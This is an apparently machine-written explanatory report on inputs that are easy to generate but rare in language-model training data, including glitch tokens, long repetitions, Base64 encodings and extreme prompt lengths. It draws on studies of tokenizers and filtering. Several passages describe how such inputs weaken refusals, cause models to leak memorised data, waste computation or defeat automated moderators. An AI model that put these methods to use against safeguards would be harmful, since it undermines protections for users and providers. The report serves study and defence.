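# Inputs that are easy to generate but almost absent from language-model training text

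## What makes an input cheap to produce and rare in training?

In this report, an input is easy to generate if a short rule can produce it, and rare if it hardly occurs in a model's training data. Examples include one word repeated ten thousand times, a fragment of a username that is in the model's vocabulary but not in its training text, a question rewritten in an encoding meant for machines, and a prompt hundreds of pages long. Large language models learn to continue text from trillions of words, many of them collected from the web, and they work best on inputs that resemble that text. They often fail on inputs like these, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that an attacker can use.

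### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units such as words or word fragments, and replaces each token with a number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats.

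Their toy sample has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins a final "r" to the mark that ends a word. The next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth joins "e" to the final "r". When the tokenizer is given "lower", a word the sample does not contain, it splits the word into letters, applies the merges in order, and ends with two tokens, "low" and "er". It can break almost any new word into known pieces this way. The sequence it normally produces for a text is called the text's canonical tokenization. The same letters can be split in other ways, such as "lo", "w" and "er", but the tokenizer does not normally produce those splits.

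Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of faulty vocabulary entries. The model uses each token's number to look up an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token in later computation. In the largest Llama 3 model, this list has 16,384 entries and passes through 126 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

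In each layer, a step called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines the output of this step as a weighted sum. Each position has a list of numbers, called its value, and a comparison between positions sets how much each value counts. The weights add up to one, so when one position's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls.

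### Two stages of training

Training sets all these numbers, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of collected text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, partly from example answers and partly from human preferences between answers. Meta also added its safety measures during post-training, which is when most models learn to refuse harmful requests.

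The stages differ enormously in size. Olmo 3's developers published the data for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, while *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training at 45 billion, less than a hundredth as much. Long inputs also get a small share. Olmo 3 learned to handle them in a separate stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size. Llama 3's main pretraining likewise used windows of about 8,000 tokens, and Meta raised the limit to 128,000 only afterwards.

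### Short rules and absent sequences

An input is easy to produce and rare in training if a short program can print it and the training data contains few occurrences of it or anything like it. The length in bits of the shortest program that prints an input is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

Neither a short rule nor rarity is enough by itself. The alphabet follows a very short rule but appears all over the web, and nearly every possible sequence is rare. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows 128,256¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹⁰⁸, different sequences of 1,000 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ sequences of that length, because at most one starts at each token. Even if all of them were different, they would make up about one in 10⁵⁰⁹⁵ of the possible sequences.

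Even at a length of three tokens, there are 2.1 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences, over a hundred times more than the corpus can hold. Collecting more text barely helps. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, which improves the odds of including a given sequence by a factor of 2.4.

Nearly every paragraph that a user types is a sequence that never appeared in training, but models can mostly handle these paragraphs because they consist of familiar words in familiar arrangements. The definition therefore needs the phrase "or anything like it", even though the phrase is vague.

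Short rules pick out very few of the absent sequences. A program is itself a string of bits. There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, which makes fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits. Each prints at most one input. For k = 100 the bound is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, far too many for anyone to test, but a vanishing share of 10⁵¹⁰⁸. A sequence of 1,000 tokens picked at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than the 17,000 bits it takes to list its tokens. (How to enumerate inputs by short programs is a separate problem.)

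A 22-character line of Python, or 176 bits, can print "word " 10,000 times. If each repetition is one token, listing the same input token by token takes about 170,000 bits, nearly a thousand times as many. Making the input ten times longer adds one character to the code.

With Llama 3's vocabulary, only 128,256 of the roughly 10⁵¹⁰⁸¹ possible sequences of 10,000 tokens consist of a single repeated token. None of them could have appeared whole in Llama 3's main pretraining, which used a window of 8,000 tokens. The later long-context stage had room for them, but Meta's filters for web text removed lines of repeated content. A small child understands the task of repeating a word, but *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT and the first two generations of Llama among the models that fail at it and drift into unrelated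 text, a failure any ordinary user can trigger.

### Trouble with both measures

Description length doesn't measure how hard an input is to find. Suppose that twenty tokens of gibberish happen to break a model's refusals. Listing them takes about 340 bits, not many more than the line of Python, but finding them takes much more computation. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how attackers find such strings by optimisation. They define a score for success, then search for a string that works, often using gradients (calculations from the model's internals that show which change would raise the score). Such strings also tend to be rare. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found that effective attacks rely on pairs of neighbouring tokens that real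 text seldom or never contains. They also counted the arithmetic operations each attack needs, since some attacks need so many that few people could run them.

A "short rule" therefore has to be one that runs quickly and that somebody can write down without first searching for what breaks the model. The line between such rules and optimised strings is still blurry. Anyone can copy an optimised string once it is public, and Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that random changes to a prompt, which are easy to generate and use no feedback from the model, weaken refusals in several model families.

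Rarity is no easier to define. Boreiko and colleagues built a table of two-token sequences from a trillion-token corpus and used it to compute a text's perplexity, which is roughly how surprising each token is given the one before it. Their filter checks the text in sliding windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text through. It works for unusual token pairs, but it can't distinguish eight repetitions of a word from 10,000, because every window inside the repetition looks the same.

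Perplexity under a full language model is an even worse measure of rarity here. *RepetitionCurse* (2025), a study of highly repetitive prompts, measured their perplexity with Llama 3 8B and found it lower than that of natural text or code. This is unsurprising because after 999 copies of a word, the thousandth is easy to predict. But easily predicted inputs can still be rare in training text, so a filter that flags only high-perplexity text will miss these prompts.

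### Four families

Four families of input fit the definition reasonably well:

- Rare tokens are vocabulary entries that hardly occur in the training data, and 17 bits are enough to name any one of them.
- Repetition means a word, token or short phrase that recurs hundreds or thousands of times.
- Unusual encodings present ordinary content in a form that models seldom meet, such as Base64 (a standard way to write any data in 64 printable characters) or a non-canonical tokenization.
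- Extreme lengths run from nearly empty prompts to ones that fill or exceed the model's limit.

The encodings fit the definition a little loosely. A Base64 message is as hard to describe as the message inside it, and only the conversion has a short rule. The same goes for a long prompt filled with varied text. In these cases, the attacker can make the form unusual with little effort, whatever the content.

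This report groups the four families together for analysis. Researchers mostly study them separately, with different names and tests, and no established work appears to treat them as one class. The families may not share a mechanism. A model may fail on a rare token because it never learned what the token stands for, and on a long repetition because of how attention works, even when the repeated word is as common as "the".

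### Absent from which data?

"Rare in training" can refer to three different bodies of data, and the consequences differ.

Land and Bartolo note that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset than the model's training data. A string missing from this dataset gets no token of its own. The tokenizer instead splits it into smaller tokens, which is inefficient, but those tokens may be common in the model's training data.

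The reverse case, in which a string was frequent in the tokenizer's data but is missing from pretraining, causes more trouble because the vocabulary has a token for it that the model has hardly ever processed. Land and Bartolo call such a token under-trained. Some under-trained tokens are glitch tokens, which make a model behave wrongly, for example by failing to repeat them. A token can go unused even when the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text. Sennrich and colleagues mention the fragment "safeguar", which stayed in the vocabulary even though every occurrence in their training text had merged into "safeguard".

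Safety training is the third body of data, and an input can be rare there even when the model can interpret it correctly. NIST uses the term "mismatched generalization" for attacks that use inputs outside the range of a model's safety training but within the range of its capabilities. Such mismatches are plausible because safety training is much smaller than pretraining. Olmo 3's 45 billion tokens of post-training also had to cover mathematics, code and general chat, so only part of that data covered refusals. An encoding that appears occasionally in trillions of tokens of pretraining can easily be missing from the safety examples.

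A claim that an input is rare therefore needs to specify the stage of training. A glitch token and a Base64 request may both count as rare, but the model fails to process the glitch token correctly, while it can decode the Base64 request even when its safeguards don't catch it.

### Attackers, accidents and harms

The attacker needs only to send inputs and read the replies, which NIST calls query access, and can know almost nothing about the model's internals, which NIST calls black-box knowledge. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through the interfaces that everybody uses. Rare tokens are a partial exception, since they are much easier to find with a copy of the tokenizer or the model's weights. For open models, however, both can be downloaded.

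The sender doesn't have to be the user. Many systems now let a model fetch web pages and files on its own, so whoever controls a page controls part of the input. There may also be no attacker. Land and Bartolo point out that under-trained tokens can turn up in data by accident and break an application. A log file that repeats the same error line thousands of times could plausibly do something similar.

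NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups, and cheap, rare inputs bear on each:

- **Integrity.** The model gives a wrong or irrelevant answer, which matters most when other software acts on it.
- **Privacy.** A model that abandons its task (researchers call this divergence) may emit passages of training data that it has memorised.
- **Misuse.** Refusals weaken, and the model complies with a harmful request that it would turn down in plain English.
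- **Availability.** The input wastes computation.

The availability problem is now a research area in its own right. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make models generate far more text than a task needs, including ones that trap them in repetitive loops. The extra text reduces the number of requests providers can serve and raises their costs, while users face delays and larger bills. Many of these attacks are not easy to devise because they depend on optimisation with access to the model's internals.

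*RepetitionCurse* describes an easier method, which is to use highly repetitive prompts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, these prompts can overload some sub-networks while others sit idle. Filtering by perplexity is an impractical defence because a threshold strict enough to catch the repetitive prompts would also reject legitimate code.

Weakening a model's refusals does damage only when the request is harmful. Text with nothing objectionable in it can still cause wrong answers, leaks and wasted computation, and a filter that looks for dangerous topics will let it pass.

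## Why does training text leave these gaps?

Developers create many of these gaps on purpose. The raw web is full of repeated lines, machine-readable strings and nearly empty pages, and developers remove most of these before training because they expect such text to make a model worse. Other gaps are unintended and arise because the vocabulary often comes from different text than the model learns from, and because post-training uses a far smaller and narrower set of examples than pretraining does.

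### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from this archive and kept 38.7 billion, about 15%, after applying a series of simple rules.

| Rule | Documents removed (billions) | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 2.3 | 0.9% |
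| Too short or too long | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Boilerplate lines | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Questionable sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% |

A page that breaks several rules counts only against the first, so the shares depend partly on the order.

Many of these rules go back to Gopher, a model that DeepMind described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). That paper treats heavy repetition as a sign of poor quality and sets 13 limits on it. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, still use all 13 unchanged in a recent pipeline, along with other rules. To stay in their English collection, a page must pass tests that include these:

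- **Length.** The page has 50 to 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters.
- **Symbols.** There is at most one symbol for every ten words, and at least 80% of words contain a letter. Digits make up at most 15% of the characters.
- **Ordinary English.** A language classifier is at least 65% confident that the page is English. At least 20% of the words are stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "of", and there are at least two of them.
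- **Repeated lines.** At most 30% of lines are duplicates, and they hold at most 20% of the characters. The same limits apply to paragraphs.
- **Repeated phrases.** The most common two-word sequence accounts for at most 20% of the characters, with limits of 18% for three words and 16% for four. Five-word sequences that occur more than once may cover 15%, and this limit falls by one point per extra word, to 10% for ten words.

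The length rule mostly removes short pages. In a sample of the web, Gowtham and colleagues rejected 9 million pages for having too few words and only 5,969 for having too many, though the long pages averaged almost 300,000 tokens.

Other corpora set different limits, so how rare an input is depends on which filters the text went through. *The German Commons* (2025), a German collection, limits the most common two-word sequence to 7% of the characters and repeated five-word sequences to 39%. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, justifies removing repeated phrases on the grounds that they can teach a model to repeat itself.

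### Two pages run through the rules

A page of "word" written 10,000 times passes the rules on length, average word length (four letters) and symbols, but fails because it contains no stop words. If the language classifier accepts it as English, a page that repeats "that" passes the stop-word rule but fails every limit on repeated phrases. For example, "that that" covers the whole page, and the limit is 20%. If each word is on its own line, nearly all the lines are also duplicates.

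Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so 3,000 bytes of English become 4,000 characters. Without line breaks, the result counts as one word, below the minimum of 50. Breaking it every 76 characters, as e-mail programs do, makes 53 "words", but their average length is about 75 characters, above the maximum of 10.

A page is more likely to pass if it also contains ordinary text. Adding the same unbroken string to an article of 1,000 five-letter words raises the average word length only to about nine, so the article passes. Gowtham and colleagues' line cleaner cuts lines of fewer than two words, so it deletes the string when it is on its own line, but the string can remain if it is in the middle of a sentence.

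All the limits are proportions, so a long page can also pass with a long stretch of repetition. For example, an otherwise varied text of nearly 100,000 words could contain the same word several thousand times in a row.

### Duplicates

Deduplication, the removal of copies, cuts the corpus further. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the remaining documents. They then deleted near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion documents. Finally, they removed repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more, which took out 14% of the text.

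Deduplication removes much of the text in repetitive pages. The search for near-copies compares the sets of five-token sequences that two documents contain. A page with 1,000 copies of "word" and one with 10,000 contain the same few sequences, so they count as duplicates and only one is kept. The 500-byte rule would then cut that page to little more than 500 bytes, or about 100 repetitions.

After deduplication, Ettinger and colleagues used a classifier to score each page by its resemblance to chat logs and good answers to questions. They discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic, which favours ordinary prose even more.

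### Encoded data in code

Base64 is more likely to appear in source code than in prose, because programmers use it to store images and keys inside text files. Developers of code datasets therefore have rules for it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a filter that looks for unbroken Base64 strings of at least 64 characters, and for similar runs of hexadecimal or Unicode codes. It deletes a file if one such string exceeds 1,024 characters or if such strings together fill more than half the file. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes a rule against words of more than 20 characters because they often signal "meaningless content such as base64 data". The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* (2026) rewrites Base64 strings in source code, web pages and configuration files instead of deleting whole files.

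The StarCoder 2 filter allows short encoded messages through. An encoded string of 800 characters can stay in a larger file, and it holds 600 bytes, or roughly 100 words of English. Many requests that a user might send to a chatbot are shorter than that.

### How much junk survives

Repetition is common in web text before filtering. The repetition rules in *FLUX* removed 19.4 billion tokens, about half as many as the entire pipeline kept.

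Very long runs are much scarcer. The developers of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removed documents in which a token or sequence repeats more than 100 times. According to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-generated websites, this rule removed 0.003% of Dolma's characters. If it removed the same share of tokens, that would be about 90 million, which is still as much text as hundreds of novels.

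Repetition below such a threshold can still disrupt training. The developers of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, saw sudden spikes in their training loss, a measure of prediction error. According to *TokenSmith* (2025), they inspected the batches responsible and found sequences with repeated phrases. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they then removed documents with 32 or more repetitions. They also read samples of their code data, found files in binary encodings, and added a rule against files in which one word makes up over 30% of the text.

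OLMo 2's training program also guards against repetition. When a block of up to 13 tokens occurs 32 or more times in a row, the program ignores the prediction error for the whole surrounding chunk of 4,096 tokens, so the model learns nothing from that chunk. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted 7,814 documents, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, into a rerun of one training stage. The rule affected 18 of these documents, two of which had no influence on the model at all. Such repetition therefore does occur in ordinary documents, though rarely, and the program prevents the model from learning from it.

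No comparable count seems to exist for Base64. Because models can decode it, a fair amount probably gets through.

### Vocabularies built on other data

A clean corpus can still leave tokens untrained if the tokenizer's vocabulary was built from different text. Comparing two models that use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer is close to an experiment. The tokenizer's developers built it on the Pile, an open text collection, and trained GPT-NeoX 20B on the same collection. OLMo v1.7, an earlier model in the OLMo series, was trained on different text.

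Land and Bartolo used the embeddings of GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 to pick the 2% of tokens that looked most likely to be under-trained, 993 in each model. They then tested each token with prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and counted it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They confirmed 10 such tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B and 178 in OLMo v1.7.

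The two models also differ in size, at 20 billion and 7 billion parameters, but size probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pythia 6.7B, another model trained on the Pile, had only 14 under-trained tokens. Part of the gap may come from differences in how unused embeddings were treated during training. Still, models that borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer show a similar pattern. Land and Bartolo confirmed 103 under-trained tokens in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2 itself.

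Even a single document can put strange tokens into a vocabulary, because byte-pair encoding ignores how many documents a pair comes from. Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens in StarCoder 2 because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Some came from one file of Base64 strings, and others from one file that repeated a long piece of placeholder Latin. If a developer filters out such a file only after building the tokenizer, the file's tokens stay in the vocabulary, but the model isn't trained on the text that contained them.

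Borrowing a vocabulary is nonetheless common and has advantages. OLMo 2's developers replaced the GPT-NeoX vocabulary with OpenAI's larger one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a small trial, this raised the average score on one set of benchmarks from 59.8 to 60.6. Olmo 3 still uses that vocabulary, so its tokens reflect the text that OpenAI chose, even though its training data passed through the filters described above.

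### The narrowness of post-training

Post-training involves less filtering of junk because people assemble the examples for particular purposes, but choosing examples this way leaves out even more. Banaei and colleagues, who reran the official recipe for OLMo 2 1B, report that it uses 861,812 example conversations, 371,767 pairs of better and worse answers, and two sets of prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. One set has 29,689 prompts on mathematics and following instructions, and the other has 7,499 on mathematics alone.

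No example conversation exceeds 4,096 tokens. Even if every one reached that limit, they would total 3.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. The limit excludes any prompt that repeats a word 10,000 times, and a harmful request in Base64 would be among the examples only if somebody had thought to include it.

### Measuring absence

When developers publish a corpus, others can check whether something is missing from it. Search tools such as infini-gram use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. The number of matching entries is the phrase's exact count.

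Such counts work well for single tokens and repeated phrases but less well for encodings, since the absence of one Base64 string doesn't show whether others are present. A pattern that matches any long run of Base64 characters, like StarCoder 2's, suits encodings better. Near matches are also hard to exclude. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with the documents they planned to insert. They removed 156 candidates but caution that shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain. A search will also find passages that the training program ignored, so a match doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text.

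Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they have to infer what is missing. One approach, membership inference, judges whether a text was in the training data from the probabilities the model gives it. Banaei and colleagues tested several such methods on documents that appeared once in OLMo 2's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, methods that used only the model scored at most 0.57. Even with a twin model trained on almost identical data but without those documents, their main test detected only 3.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected most documents once they had appeared between four and eight times. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a text was absent, particularly since the text may have appeared only once.

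Gaps are easier to detect for individual tokens. Land and Bartolo asked closed models to repeat suspicious strings and found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. If a model's weights are public and only its training data is secret, researchers can look for such tokens without prompting the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a well-known glitch token of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from its output-layer weights alone.

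It would be circular to infer from a model's failure that an input was rare in training, and then explain the failure by that rarity. Models also fail on common inputs, so the claim that an input was rare needs separate evidence.

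## What do rarely trained tokens do to a model?

Tokens that a model has hardly ever processed in training first attracted wide attention in early 2023, through an accidental discovery. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of related tokens and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept coming up, though they were unrelated to the clusters. These strings included " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

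Rarely trained tokens can cause a model to misread its input. ChatGPT read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Over many attempts, it also reliably repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception".

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed to repeat a few thousand. ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of these when given them in lists of 50. Rumbelow and Watkins called 241 of the remaining tokens "merely confused" and the other 133 "truly weird". The "merely confused" tokens are mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

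Some of GPT-3's replies to certain rarely trained tokens were evasive ("I can't hear you"), some contained an unrelated word or spelled out a nonsense word letter by letter, and a few were insults ("You're a jerk"). Some replies also changed between attempts at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token and so should always give the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. By mid-February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, though an older GPT-3 model still did.

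A follow-up paper, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports a more controlled test on three models whose embeddings are public. Each prompt gave three examples of a string being repeated and then a new string.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
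| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the most informative comparison because they, too, were probably absent from the models' training text. They were random letters and digits, and the tokenizer splits such strings into short, common tokens. The models can copy an unfamiliar string if they have learned the tokens that make it up, but a glitch token reaches the model as a single unit with no smaller parts to copy.

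SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Its most active members posted tens of thousands of comments or more. Their names probably appeared often enough in the tokenizer's data to become tokens, while the models' training data left out most of these comments. Some of the comments may have remained, which could explain why a model would misread one of these names as a number, since the names nearly always appeared next to numbers.

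### How an embedding stays untrained

A language model represents each token it reads with an input embedding. Its last layer produces a list of numbers, h, which the model compares with every token's output embedding to get a score for that token. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings for input and output, and these are called tied embeddings. GPT-J has untied embeddings, meaning two separate tables.

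In an untied model, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. If it never appears, its gradient is always zero, and the embedding keeps the random values it started with. The exception is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99997. Half of its size is gone after about 23,000 steps, and only 5% is left after 100,000. A token that appears once early in training can therefore lose most of what the model learned about it. (Some developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, so unused ones stay where they started.)

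Output embeddings behave differently because the model scores the whole vocabulary at every position. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient for that token's output embedding is (p − 1) × h when the token is correct and p × h when it isn't, where h is the final hidden state. Each training step therefore moves the correct token's embedding towards h and all the others away from it. An unused token is never correct, so training only ever pushes its embedding away. All the unused tokens go through the same sequence of h's, so their embeddings end up pointing in roughly the same direction, opposite to whatever the h's have in common. The push weakens as p approaches zero.

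With tied embeddings, this push also changes the token's input embedding. The input embeddings of unused tokens end up close together, so the model can hardly distinguish these tokens.

The distances Rumbelow and Watkins measured fit this account fairly well. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.00 from the centre of all the embeddings, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away. In GPT-2 small, the nearest tokens are also mostly glitch tokens and unused bytes, at about 1.53 compared with an average of 3.39. In GPT-2 XL, however, such tokens are the farthest from the centre, at about 3.33 compared with an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started from different random values. In all three models, the 19 or so most extreme tokens are at almost the same distance from the centre, as we would expect if they had bunched together, though equal distances don't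 prove that they did.

This bunching makes model weights harder to interpret. Miyashita found that words printed with the old long s, such as "itſelf", form the tightest cluster in the output embeddings of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their average similarity is 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large number of old books. But tokens absent from a model's training data also cluster tightly, so the old books may have been mainly in the data used to build the tokenizer.

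A model asked to repeat an under-trained token may fail to recognise it in the input or fail to produce it in the output. One user asked ChatGPT what a glitch token made of three Chinese characters meant, then told it to repeat the question. ChatGPT replied "What is?", as if the characters weren't there. GPT-3's "I can't hear you" would also make sense as a reply to a request with a gap in it.

A model may instead recognise a rarely trained token but score it too low to write it. A low score doesn't always keep the token out of the output. GPT-3 produced the glitch token " Dragonbound" when asked to repeat a different one, but never when asked for " Dragonbound" itself.

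Neither failure explains what the models output instead. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of GPT-3's many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the model can repeat without difficulty. They found no reason for this, and the insults are also unexplained.

### Where under-trained tokens come from

Many under-trained tokens are fragments left over from byte-pair encoding, like Sennrich and colleagues' "safeguar". Some are nested: "reportprint" is part of "embedreportprint", which is part of "cloneembedreportprint", which is part of "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". If the shorter strings nearly always appear inside the longest one, the tokenizer almost never outputs them as separate tokens. Not every fragment is under-trained, though. "ysics" is probably common enough in training, but only as the end of a longer word, so the model completes it.

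Other tokens are complete strings from text that the model's developers later left out or cut back. These strings, which anyone can type, include usernames, pieces of web-shop code ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline") and pieces of game software (" guiActiveUnfocused").

A third kind consists of partial characters. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and two to four for most other characters. Many tokenizers merge bytes without regard to character boundaries, so some tokens contain only part of a character. The vocabulary also needs an entry for every possible byte, including some that never appear in valid UTF-8, such as the eleven highest. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer tokens than Unicode has characters either cannot represent some text or allows invalid sequences.

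Some tokens are unreachable, meaning no text produces them. Land and Bartolo test for this by converting a token to text and back. If the result is a different token or several tokens, the original is unreachable. The usual cause is a mistake in the tokenizer's configuration or a conflict between the learned merges and entries that developers added by hand.

Developers reserve tokens for control purposes or future use. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that serve only to round its vocabulary up to 50,400.

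Ordinary users can't normally trigger unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces, or reserved tokens, which most services don't let users enter. These tokens matter mainly when software passes token numbers directly to a model or fails to clean its input. An attacker who can only type text has to use the other three kinds.

### Well-trained tokens that fail in pairs

A model can also fail on tokens it has seen often if it has hardly ever seen them together. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of tokens that contain partial characters in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. In one pair, the first token contains the first two bytes of a Hindi letter, and the second contains the letter's last byte followed by a complete Chinese character. Together they form valid text, but these two characters almost never appear next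 to each other.

To build such pairs, Jang and colleagues looked for a token that ends partway through a character and another that supplies exactly the missing bytes. They then converted each pair to text and back, and kept it only if the tokenizer returned the same two tokens. As a rough test of rarity, they required the text to mix writing systems. Llama 3.1's 1,224 partial-character tokens form about 71,000 valid pairs, and Command-R's 2,956 form about 1.5 million. A short program can generate these pairs from the tokenizer alone.

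To separate this effect from poor training, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by how well trained the tokens' embeddings looked, discarded the lower half, and built up to 100 pairs per model from the rest. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with almost the same ranks. For each pair, they gave the model four prompts that required it to repeat the text, and they counted a failure only if it got all four wrong. They also repeated the test with the same text split at character boundaries.

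| Model | Pairs of partial characters | Pairs of complete tokens | Partial-character pairs, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the strongest evidence that the tokens cause the failures. With the new split, failures fell in four of the five models and almost disappeared in Mistral-Nemo, even though the split is longer and the tokenizer would never produce it. The text is the same in both conditions, so its strangeness can't explain the difference.

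It may explain part of the problem in Exaone, which still failed on half the pairs and on a fifth of the ordinary ones. Command-R didn't improve at all. Jang and colleagues wonder whether its vocabulary, about twice the size of the other models', left some tokens with less training, but they couldn't tell.

The proposed explanation for the general pattern is that a partial character means little by itself. The last byte of the Hindi letter can complete many unrelated characters, so the model needs the neighbouring token to interpret it. In training, it appears beside only a few kinds of neighbour, because the missing part has to come from another partial character or a single byte. When the neighbour is unfamiliar, the model has very little information for interpreting the partial character.

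In software that needs to copy text exactly, a model that can't reproduce a variable name or database entry may corrupt the data it is working on. Jang and colleagues also suggest that someone could choose a username that an automated moderator can't write, and so can't act on. Because the token pairs differ between tokenizers, they could also reveal which model runs behind an anonymous service.

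### Failures in everyday tasks

Repeating a string is an artificial test, but rarely trained tokens can also cause errors in normal use. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an ordinary-looking example in *GlitchPatch*. A model asked about "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts. A programmer could easily run into this, because the library's software packages use the unspaced name.

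Tang and colleagues randomly drew 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested them in three tasks. The models averaged 43.7% accuracy when answering a question about something whose name contained the token, 39.5% when copying a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly, and 52.6% when completing code that used the token as a name. They failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. This failure rate ranged from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for the small Gemma 4 E4B, so a larger model helped only a little.

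The failures tend to fall on the same tokens. If failures on different tasks were independent, about 91% of the tokens would cause at least one. The actual figure is 70.7%, much closer to the lowest possible figure of 60.5%, which is the failure rate on copying alone. A token that a model can't copy is therefore likely to cause failures on other tasks too.

The 70.7% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, far more than the under-trained tokens, and includes many tokens that the model simply can't spell. Second, models also make mistakes on ordinary words. The best available comparison uses the same text with different tokens. When Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same strings,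 average accuracy across the three tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so at least 22 percentage points of the failures come from the way the tokenizer splits the string.

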